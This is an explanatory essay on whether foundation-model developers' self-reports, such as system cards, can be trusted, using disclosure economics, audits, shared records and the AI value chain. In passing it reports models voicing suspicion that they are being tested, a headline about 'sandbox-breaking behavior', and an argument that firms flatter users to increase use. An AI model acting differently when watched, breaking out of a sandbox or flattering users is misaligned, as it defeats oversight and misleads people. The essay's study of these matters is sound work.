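# Can Foundation-Model Developers Be Trusted to Report on Their Own Models? Self-Reporting, Shared Records and Independent Audits

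## What developers report about their models, and who depends on it

Most of what outsiders know about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that build and sell them. A company tests its model and publishes the results when it releases the model, usually in a long document called a system card. System cards are self-reports, meaning statements in which a developer describes its own model or practices, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it.

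Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a regulator all read a developer's system card for the same model. The hospital wants to know whether the model is fit to draft answers to patients. The insurer has to decide whether to cover the harm a wrong answer might do, and at what price. The regulator has to judge whether the safeguards the developer describes exist and work. None of them ran the tests, so each has to decide how far to trust the developer, which has a financial interest in being believed.

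### Models, documents and readers

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and calls the most capable ones frontier models. European Union lawmakers use "general-purpose AI model" to mean much the same as "foundation model".

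*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near that level, and the paper includes companies that significantly extend what an existing frontier model can do. A law may define the term more narrowly, because legislators need a threshold that someone can check, such as the amount of computation used in training or the number of users.

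A system card (many people still use the older name, model card) describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from cyberattacks to medical advice. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from all its models. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how Anthropic meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

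The AI value chain has several links: suppliers of data and computing power, developers, the hosts that run models on their servers, the builders of applications, and customers. Developers' claims about their models are passed down this chain along with the product. Commure, which sells software to healthcare providers, promotes Anthropic's models to them partly by citing the tests of insurance paperwork in Anthropic's system card. A hospital that buys on that basis is relying on the developer's test at second hand. Patients are at the far end of the chain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, a figure that is itself self-reported. Most of these people will never open a system card.

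### From test run to published sentence

Anthropic reported in its September card, for example, that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 patient conversations that a grader marks against more than 48,000 criteria written by experts. That score depends on several decisions, all of which Anthropic made. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) identifies such decisions at every stage of an evaluation, from designing and running it to publishing the results and maintaining it afterward.

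Developers choose which tests to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, contained three healthcare tests. One was HealthAdminBench, which covers prior authorisations, appeals against denied claims and equipment orders, the same kinds of work that Commure mentions to its customers. The healthcare section of the September card has two tests, and neither is HealthAdminBench. A developer may drop a test because it no longer separates good models from better ones or because the result was disappointing, and outside readers cannot tell which from the omission alone.

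Results also depend on which version of a model was tested. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and keep variants without safeguards for testing. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic decides case by case which to test and names its choice. For HealthBench it tested Fable with the safeguards on, and whenever they blocked a reply, another model, Claude Opus 5, answered instead. The 66.7% score therefore describes a product in which a second model can step in. That is arguably what a hospital wants to know about, but a regulator worried about misuse needs results with the safeguards off, because a model can look less dangerous with them on than it would be if somebody broke them. Developers also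 sometimes use one version's results for another. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treated that model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter.

The effort setting also matters, because current models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. Anthropic ran HealthBench at the maximum setting. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper bound, and safety at the lowest setting, because that is how most people use the model. Both choices are sensible, but the capability and safety results come from the same model working under different conditions.

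The scoring also involves choices. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the grader and averaged five trials. It also published a second score of 60%, after a correction that penalises long-winded answers. Both scores are accurate, but someone promoting the model would quote a different one from a sceptic. In June Anthropic had charted only the corrected scores.

Anthropic printed most of these settings beneath its chart, roughly as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to do in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Their checklist for reports on chemical and biological risk covers the number of test questions, the exact version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs, and how the grading worked. If a model did the grading, the checklist also covers whether anyone compared its marks with those of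 human experts, since automated graders can favour models from their own family. Reporting these details lets a reader allow for the developer's choices, but the developer still makes them.

The developer also decides what to publish and when. Sometimes it has good reason to withhold information, since details of a bioweapons test could help someone trying to make such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show such details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house. It also brought in outside testers, but their findings appear in a document that Anthropic wrote. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

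After publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected it twice within about two weeks. In November, Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so a hospital that found the 66.7% figure that month was reading about the previous version.

### Three ways a report can mislead

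A *false statement* contradicts what the developer did or found. It may be a lie, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's deliberate manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. It may also be a mistake. A clear example is Anthropic's June card, which described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Anthropic later corrected the card. Someone with access to the company's records could catch either kind of false statement.

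*Selective disclosure* means publishing favourable true results and leaving out unfavourable ones. Every sentence survives a fact-check, and the reader still comes away with the wrong picture. If a developer tried eight snapshots on HealthBench and printed the best score without mentioning the other seven, it would have told no lie. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, describe the same weakness in the transparency reports of social media companies. No outsider specifies the contents, so each platform can report only on matters that favour it. (The same group of researchers has scored foundation-model developers on how much they disclose.)

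The remaining case is a *sincere but incomplete report*, in which the developer publishes everything it knows but has failed to notice something. A low score on a dangerous skill may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers did not draw it out. Results are even harder to interpret when a model behaves as if it suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer's view of its evidence can also change. In June Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low". In September it changed the rating to "low", explaining that disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

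The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Fines for lying discourage false statements, and a fixed list of required contents makes selective reporting harder. Neither does much about a fault that nobody in the company has noticed, which someone outside has to look for. These problems can overlap, since a developer that suspects a test will go badly can decline to run it and then truthfully report that it found nothing.

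### Assessments, audits and shared records

In *first-party assessment*, the developer assesses itself. In *second-party assessment*, a contractor working for the developer assesses it, and in *third-party assessment*, a party independent of the developer does. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, makes the same distinctions.

Other writers define these categories differently. For Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, the second party is typically the other party to a contract, such as a government agency checking a product that it is buying. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also counts a different team inside the same company as a second party. Raji and colleagues warn that some people would apply the label "third party" even to a consultant whom the company hires and pays. This case is hard to classify because a paid auditor may have real freedom to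 reach its own conclusions or very little. Raji and colleagues advise checking who chose the assessor, who pays, what the assessor may see, and who controls publication, rather than relying on the label.

An *evaluation*, such as the HealthBench run, tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard, and it often draws on information that the public cannot see. An auditor of the HealthBench claim would ask for the logs, count the runs that Anthropic did not publish, and confirm that the version tested was the version sold, but she might never put a medical question to the model. According to *Pragmatic auditing*, international standards bodies similarly use "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance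 Levels to rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

A *shared record* is a register, log or incident file that the developer cannot alter or withhold on its own. The list of corrections at the front of Anthropic's June card is useful, but it is not a shared record because Anthropic keeps it and could remove it. Brundage and colleagues propose a public "AI assurance tracker" that would qualify. An independent oversight body would run it and list each frontier developer's stated policies, incident reports and lead auditor. An audit yields a judgement at a particular time, and a shared record preserves material for later judgements, including material that nobody thought important when it was recorded.

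### What "credible" means

A report is credible if a reader who knows the reporter's interests still has good reason to believe it. The hospital knows that Anthropic wants to sell it a model, so the 66.7% figure is credible if the hospital still has good reason to accept it.

A report *R* supports a claim *C* to the extent that P(*R* | *C*), the chance of seeing the report if the claim is true, exceeds P(*R* | not *C*), the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the insurer thinks a safeguard has a 50% chance of working. If the developer would announce that it works whether or not it does, the announcement should leave the insurer's estimate at 50%. If the developer would always announce that a working safeguard works, but would say the same of a broken one only one time in ten, the announcement should raise the estimate to about 91%.

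Some writers set a stricter condition. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes a growing literature in which evidence from evaluations counts as credible only if outsiders can scrutinise the model independently of its developer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) similarly presents third-party auditing as an answer to worries about developers' incentives to report accurately. The looser definition leaves open whether anything short of outside scrutiny, such as a legal penalty or the fear of exposure, could give a reader good enough reason to believe a report. It still requires good reason to think the developer is competent as well as honest, since a developer with every motive to be candid can still pass on a mistake it has not found.

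## When a self-interested developer would tell the truth

A developer that cares only about its own sales may still have reason to publish an accurate report, even an unflattering one. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller who knows more than the buyer will reveal what he knows. Frontier developers are in this position because they know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this information remains undisclosed.

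### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says nothing, the buyer can infer that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he gives the true number.

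The same argument applies to safety. Suppose each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and customers pay more the higher they believe the score to be. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 50, and every developer above 50 would do better to publish. The remaining silent developers would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on down to 0. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't depend on goodwill or competition. Grossman showed that it happens even with a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, a case he chose because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

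Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and chooses which to show. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. This works only if the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise, the salesman can hide a result without the buyer learning that it exists.

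Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones. A shrewd buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst result he saw, so he does not overestimate the product, but he learns less than the salesman knows. A hospital administrator who has one afternoon to read a 200-page system card is in much the same position.

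Grossman's conclusion favours leaving developers alone. If disclosure is free and anyone can check it, no law needs to require it, because a buyer who wants a particular fact can ask for it. A hospital could ask Anthropic for the HealthAdminBench score that is missing from the September card, and a refusal would be more informative than the omission. Grossman also thought that broad duties to disclose could backfire, because sellers who fear lawsuits hand over so much material, much of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer judge the seller's quality from it. He conceded that a duty might help buyers who have no idea what to ask, such as people buying a house with hidden defects. He warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about applying his policy conclusion in that case.

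### When disclosure costs something

Publishing a safety result usually costs the developer something. It may have to pay experts to grade the answers or an outside firm to confirm the score, and the details may help its competitors. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure to the economic model, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the result for Stanford students.

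Keep the scale from 0 to 100 and let publication cost *c*, measured in the same points. Call *T* the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Everyone below *T* stays silent, so the silent developers average *T*/2, and customers who work this out will credit silence with *T*/2. A developer at exactly *T* that publishes gets credit for its true score and pays the cost, which leaves it with *T* − *c*. Indifference means that the two are equal:

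*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

A cost of 20 therefore keeps every developer below 40, the lowest 40%, from publishing, and customers rate all of them at 20. If a developer at 39 published, it would end up with 19 after the cost, less than the 20 it gets by staying silent. A developer at 41 would end up with 21, so it publishes. If the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes.

Customers correctly estimate that the silent developers' average score is 20, but they cannot tell a developer that scored 38 from one that scored 2. An insurer would have to charge both the same premium. Silence here is not a sign of bad faith, because the developer that scored 38 would show its score if doing so were free.

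Disclosing good news may also harm a firm more than disclosing bad news. Smith points out that good news can draw in competitors, for example by revealing strong demand for a product that they could also make. He cites a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which some firms disclose only middling results, since poor ones lower the firm's share price and excellent ones attract rivals. A reader who always takes a developer's silence for bad news will therefore sometimes be wrong, because the developer may be guarding a discovery.

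### When readers cannot tell who has results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back even information that rivals could not use. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none.

Suppose that 75% of developers have tested their models and 25% have not, that publishing is free, and that customers cannot tell which developers have tested. Again call *T* the score below which a developer hides its result. The silent group now has two parts. The untested developers make up 0.25 of the total and average 50, because nothing is known about them. The developers that are hiding a result make up 0.75 × *T*/100 of the total and average *T*/2. Customers credit silence with the average of the whole group, and a developer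 at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals its own score:

*T* = [0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × (*T*/100) × (*T*/2)] / [0.25 + 0.75 × (*T*/100)].

Multiplying out gives 3*T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is *T* = 33⅓. To check this, suppose there are 400 developers. A hundred have not tested, and they average 50. Of the 300 that have tested, a hundred score below 33⅓, and they average 16⅔. The 200 silent developers together average 33⅓, so a developer that scored 30 gains by staying silent and one that scored 40 gains by publishing.

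The threshold rises with the share of developers that have not tested, because it is then more plausible that a silent developer has no results. If that share is *u*, the threshold is 100√*u* / (1 + √*u*). When customers know that half of all developers have not tested, a developer with a result below about 41 can hide it. When they know that only 4% have not, the threshold drops to about 17.

Smith suggests using the cost model where managers plainly have the information and Dye's model where outsiders cannot be sure that they do. His example of the second case is drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. Both models fit AI developers to some extent. Nobody doubts that Anthropic has a good idea of how its models handle medical questions in general, but readers of the September card cannot tell whether Anthropic ran HealthAdminBench on the new model.

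Dye's case also rewards developers for not testing. An untested developer gets 33 by staying silent, without paying for a test. If it expects to score 10, a test would only give it a result to hide, which a lawsuit or leak could expose.

A developer with no idea how it would score can gain from testing in private, because it can publish any score above 33 and withhold the rest. It has a one-third chance of being rated at 33 and a two-thirds chance of publishing a score, which would average 67. Its expected rating is therefore about 56, compared with 33 if it doesn't test, so a private test is worth up to about 22 points to it.

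Now suppose that customers can see who has tested. They would rate tested developers at their true scores, which average 50, and untested ones at about 50 too. The same developer would pay for a test and, on average, would not improve its rating. A rule that exposes test results without requiring tests could therefore reduce testing. The developer might still test to find and fix faults, but that motive doesn't depend on disclosure.

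### How readers treat silence in practice

All of these calculations assume that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game where a sender with private information chose what to reveal to a receiver, who then had to act on it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback.

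On the scale used above, suppose that publishing is free, that every developer has results, and that customers assume a developer that publishes nothing would score 30. Every developer below 30 will then hide its results. These developers average 15, so customers overrate them by 15 points. Customers will keep making this mistake unless they find out what the silent developers were hiding, and a hospital that buys one model every few years gets little of the repeated feedback that might correct it. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

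Even incomplete information can help buyers a lot when the seller does not choose it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built a simulated market in which people could hand decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. With no information about the systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

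In a market where bad systems were common, participants with full information, who could see both measures, avoided the bad ones but still handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters decided what to reveal in every case, so the result is better evidence for a fixed disclosure rule than for letting developers choose what to disclose.

Outside the laboratory, managers disclose more bad news than the basic economic models can explain. Smith cites a study of company forecasts that found this, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. The models leave out both motives because they assume that managers care only about today's price. This is some reason to trust developers. Anthropic, for example, raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low", which a company concerned only with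 its next sale might have kept to itself.

### Cheap talk

The unraveling argument assumes that the seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that are free to make, cannot be checked and carry no penalty if false. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". He argued that a seller who could guarantee a claim but does not might as well have said nothing.

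If developers can only make claims that customers cannot verify, unraveling never starts. A developer at 90 and a developer at 10 both say that their models are very safe. Customers learn nothing from this, so they rate both developers at 50. This is the "lemons problem", which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. Sellers of good products cannot set themselves apart, so they have less reason to stay in the market or to spend money on quality.

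Unverified claims can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. If a developer sells two models at the same price, a hospital can probably trust the developer's advice on which one handles long documents better, but it has less reason to trust the developer on whether to buy either.

System cards contain both kinds of statement. Anyone with access to Claude Fable 5.1 could run the public HealthBench questions and compare the result with Anthropic's 66.7%. A claim that the company looked hard for dangerous behaviour and found little is much closer to cheap talk for a reader with no access to the company's records. To defend the assumption that managers can make verifiable announcements, Dye (1986) noted in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. Other people can inspect test logs,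 as they can budgets, so whether a developer's claim is cheap talk depends partly on who may see the logs.

Developers can also try to seem trustworthy without offering anything to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the unraveling argument to AI firms and defines verifiable disclosure as information that makes the AI's work easier for users to check. It argues that when many similar products compete, firms can increase use of their own by displaying cues of trustworthiness and by flattering users (sycophancy). This argument about incentives is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often firms behave this way.

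Grossman proposed warranties for cases where buyers cannot check quality but can see a failure when it happens. A lawyer may be unable to prove her skill, but she can charge $1,000 if she loses and $10,000 if she wins. A developer could similarly promise to compensate a hospital for every harmful error. At $100,000 per error, a careful developer whose model makes one error a year would pay $100,000 a year, while a careless developer whose model makes ten would pay $1 million. In Grossman's model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality.

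He was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often. Warranties suit some AI harms better than others, because both sides have to be able to see the failure and agree on its cause, and the developer has to be able to pay. A wrongly coded insurance claim meets those conditions, but a model's help with a biological attack probably does not.

### Detection, penalties and self-reporting

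Penalties can make a claim credible even when the reader cannot check it, provided that somebody else might. Let *G* be what a developer gains by concealing or falsifying a result, *d* the chance that someone detects it, and *F* the penalty if they do. For a developer that weighs only money, telling the truth pays when

*d* × *F* > *G*.

If concealment would bring in $50 million of sales and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it. If the chance of detection is 50%, a penalty over $100 million is enough. The penalty includes lawsuits and lost customers as well as any statutory fine. No company can pay more than it has, so when detection is unlikely, even a severe penalty may be too small.

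The condition is harder to meet for selective disclosure. If nobody has a duty to publish an unfavourable result, *F* is only the damage to the developer's reputation. If the developer has sincerely missed a fault, only a penalty for failing to look could make a difference.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting, which environmental and safety regulators already used, to a model in which the authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm. Suppose a developer has had a serious incident, the penalty for hiding it is $600 million and the chance of detection is 10%. Hiding it then has an expected cost of $60 million. If the authority offers a fixed penalty of slightly less than $60 million to any developer that reports itself, reporting becomes cheaper than silence. Causing an incident still costs the developer about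 as much as before, so it has almost the same reason to prevent the next one.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect the people who come forward, and those people pay a definite penalty instead of risking a larger one. In the example, the developer exchanges a one-in-ten chance of losing $600 million for a penalty it can plan for.

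The offer works only as long as the authority keeps investigating developers that stay silent. If it stopped, the chance of detection would fall towards zero, and developers would stop reporting because they would lose nothing by staying silent. Self-reporting also has the same weakness as other disclosure rules, since a developer that never searches its logs for incidents will have none to report. The authority therefore has to penalise failure to search as well, or developers will benefit from not knowing about their incidents.

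### What audits and mandatory records would change

An auditor who can read a developer's logs makes detection more likely. In the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty needed for deterrence from just over $500 million to just over $100 million. The auditor also checks some claims that readers could not otherwise verify, such as how many times the developer ran a test before publishing a score. Much of this effect comes before the audit, when the developer is deciding what to write.

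If developers had to log each test in a shared record before running it, the hospital could tell whether a test with no reported score had taken place. Readers could then come close to checking Milgrom's statement, "I have reported everything I know". The rules would also have to require certain tests, because the record alone would give developers less reason to test.

Evidence from other industries gives some support for mandatory disclosure. In their review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues note that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led customers to choose better restaurants. Public report cards in healthcare also changed what providers did, but some of the change came from providers selecting patients by risk, which can improve a provider's score without improving its care. Developers could similarly game a fixed list of safety tests by training their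 models for those tests.

Outside information can also crowd out voluntary disclosure. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that the effect depends on whether concealing or disclosing is costly. When concealing or falsifying is costly, one party's disclosures can encourage another's, because a developer with bad news expects other evidence to move readers towards the truth anyway and so gains less by hiding it. When disclosing is costly, the effect can reverse. A developer with a decent score may expect an auditor's report to reveal it and so avoid the expense of publishing, and readers can even end up less informed than they would have been without the audit. Audits are therefore a more reliable remedy for deliberate concealment than for silence due to the cost of disclosure.

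None of these predictions requires developers to be dishonest. An honest developer with a score of 80 and no way to prove it is rated 50, like everyone else, and a credible audit would raise its rating to 80. In Dye's case, developers that have not tested their models have an average score of 50, but customers rate them at 33 because they cannot distinguish them from developers that are hiding bad results. A record showing that they had no results would raise their rating to 50.

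## Incentives to disclose along the AI value chain

Grossman's model has one seller and one buyer. A hospital that uses AI to question patients before their appointments depends on a longer chain of companies. Some supplied the data and computing power, one developed the model, others tested it, one hosts it and another built the application. Each company knows something that the others do not, and when it withholds that information, someone else often bears the consequences.

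One company can occupy several links in the AI value chain. Google, for example, develops its own models and runs other developers' models for its cloud customers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, suggests that responsibility may be easier to assign when one company covers the whole chain, but that outsiders can see less of what happens inside the company.

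### Suppliers of data and computing power

A data supplier knows where its text, images or labels came from and what permission the owners gave. Openness might help it sell properly licensed data, but could also reveal its prices to rivals or give evidence to a copyright owner. Developers also worry about giving evidence to copyright owners. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, argues that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and mentions one case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. If supplier and developer both keep quiet, authors cannot tell whether anyone used their work, and application builders cannot check that they are complying with the licences.

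Some suppliers of training data are AI developers themselves, because a model can be trained partly on text that another model generated. *Model Maps* (2026) warns that developers may refuse to name such sources, claiming they are trade secrets. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not exactly where it came from. A hospital using such a model therefore has no way to find out whether it inherited a fault from an older one.

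A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rented and for how long, so it could check the developer's claims about how much computation it used in training. This would help regulators apply laws that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. But the developer is the provider's customer, and the provider risks losing business if it discloses what its customers do. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold but may not know how the buyers used them.

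The provider may also hold the data on energy use. Some developers gave this as their reason for not reporting it in 2024, but it cannot explain every omission. Wan and colleagues found that Google and Amazon, which said they trained on their own computers, also disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

### Developers and outside testers

The developer knows which tests it ran, which versions it rejected and what worried its staff. Publishing strong capability results helps it sell the model. It has less incentive to publish results about risk, since a customer who is later harmed could use them in a lawsuit. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies might suppress such information unless the law gave them some protection for sharing it.

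In early 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on 100 items for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and 14 submitted reports. The index is the best record of developers' own explanations for withholding information. Some cited legal exposure, especially over training data, or trade secrets, especially over model design. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said it could not share its training data with anyone because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

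Other developers did not have the information and would have had to pay to produce it. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to approve a disclosure, which was a serious obstacle. A few developers said that computing providers had the energy figures and that customers further down the chain knew how people were using the model.

Developers gave these reasons to researchers who were grading them, so they had some motive to choose respectable ones. They also disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items during the exercise, which suggests that they had no strong reason for some of their earlier silence. Openness is possible despite lawsuits and trade secrets, since in 2025 IBM disclosed everything the index asked about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. However, IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10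 million, and a company that spends far more may have more valuable secrets to protect.

Outside testers see things that customers never will, but mostly on the developer's terms. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier developers largely decide who does the testing and who pays for it, and they influence what testers examine and publish. A tester that publishes a damaging finding may gain a reputation for independence but lose access to the developer's next model.

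Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) describes a contract that can bar a tester from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that testers it has already worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new testers. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and that testers may disclose whether it made major cuts.

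The prospect of losing access can affect a report even without such a clause. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated an incident at OpenAI, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their drafting and editing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving testers full editorial control, and legal protection when they report findings through an agreed process. If testers can't report freely, customers may wrongly assume that a tester who says nothing found no problems.

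### Model hosts, application builders and customers

A model host knows what is running on its servers. It can cut costs by quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists quantization, hardware and software versions among the details that can alter a model's behaviour. A host that discloses that it runs a less precise version may lose business to one that discloses nothing.

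*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored seven hosts on four kinds of disclosure. Six hosts met three of the four, and the main gaps were in disclosing changes such as quantization and updates to the underlying model. An application builder that isn't told about such a change may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software.

The application builder knows what instructions it gives the model, what records the model can consult and what users complain about. Good documentation can win it customers, but its instructions may be all that distinguishes it from rivals using the same model, so it has a reason to keep them secret. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who sell AI systems to American local governments or work for public bodies that buy or assess them. One vendor called its methods "our edge". If the builder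 says too little, its customers must discover the product's limits themselves.

A hospital knows what its staff use the application for and where the application fails. Reporting a fault to the builder could get it fixed, but reporting also takes staff time, raises questions of patient confidentiality and creates a written record that a patient's lawyer could ask for. If the hospital keeps quiet, other hospitals may make the same mistake, and the developer may never hear of the fault.

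A patient knows what she told the application and what happened to her afterwards. She has little to lose by complaining, but she probably doesn't know which model was involved or even that anything went wrong. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that downstream companies need a way to report problems to the supplier best able to fix them. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues advises that anyone who finds a specific security flaw warn the companies that can fix it before telling the public.

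### How responsibility gets lost

A developer cannot see every use of its model, and an application builder usually cannot inspect the model. When something goes wrong, each can sincerely blame the other.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service then classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a response suited to a crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. The language model responded suitably to the classification it was given, so testing that model alone would miss the problem.

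Similarly, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that people often cannot tell whether discrimination resulted from the original model, the changes made for a particular application, or misuse. It recommends that developers disclose who is using their models and in which fields, which would at least let investigators know whom to ask.

Companies have good reason to publish the limits of their responsibility. All 13 developers in the 2025 index published their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues say can help them defend themselves in court. Kuehnert and colleagues found that some application builders similarly stressed on disclosure forms that performance depended on the customer's data or how the customer used the product. The firm that deals with the public may also be the least able to fix problems. Brown warns that small companies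 may lack the power or access to deal with every risk in a system they sell.

### A model update in a medical application

*Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes chatbots that help patients complete medical questionnaires. The researchers found that instructions that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed adjusting with GPT-5, and that instructions that had made GPT-4o "friendly enough" made GPT-5.1 "too friendly". They noticed these changes during development, before any hospital depended on the software.

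Suppose a hospital already uses such an application. The software requests the model by a general name, or alias, which the model's developer can point to a newer version without any change to the application's code. One night the developer does this. The new version scores higher on HealthBench, but it is so reassuring that patients play down their pain. Nurses see milder answers and give some patients later appointments.

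The developer knew the date of the switch and had probably tested the new version on many medical questions, but not with this builder's instructions, which can greatly affect performance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results are relevant and found that newer versions lost some abilities that older ones had. For nearly all the model families, the losses were much greater with one set of instructions than with another. The developer could therefore truthfully report an overall improvement without knowing that this application had got worse.

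The builder could have found the problem by repeating its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that developers publish release notes but rarely say what got worse, so builders must work out the effects afterwards. It proposes that builders test for the risks of their application before accepting an update. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that without such tests, faults go undetected until users complain. These patients may never complain, because they have no reason to connect a late appointment with a friendly chatbot.

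| Party | What it could have known | Reasons to tell or keep quiet | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
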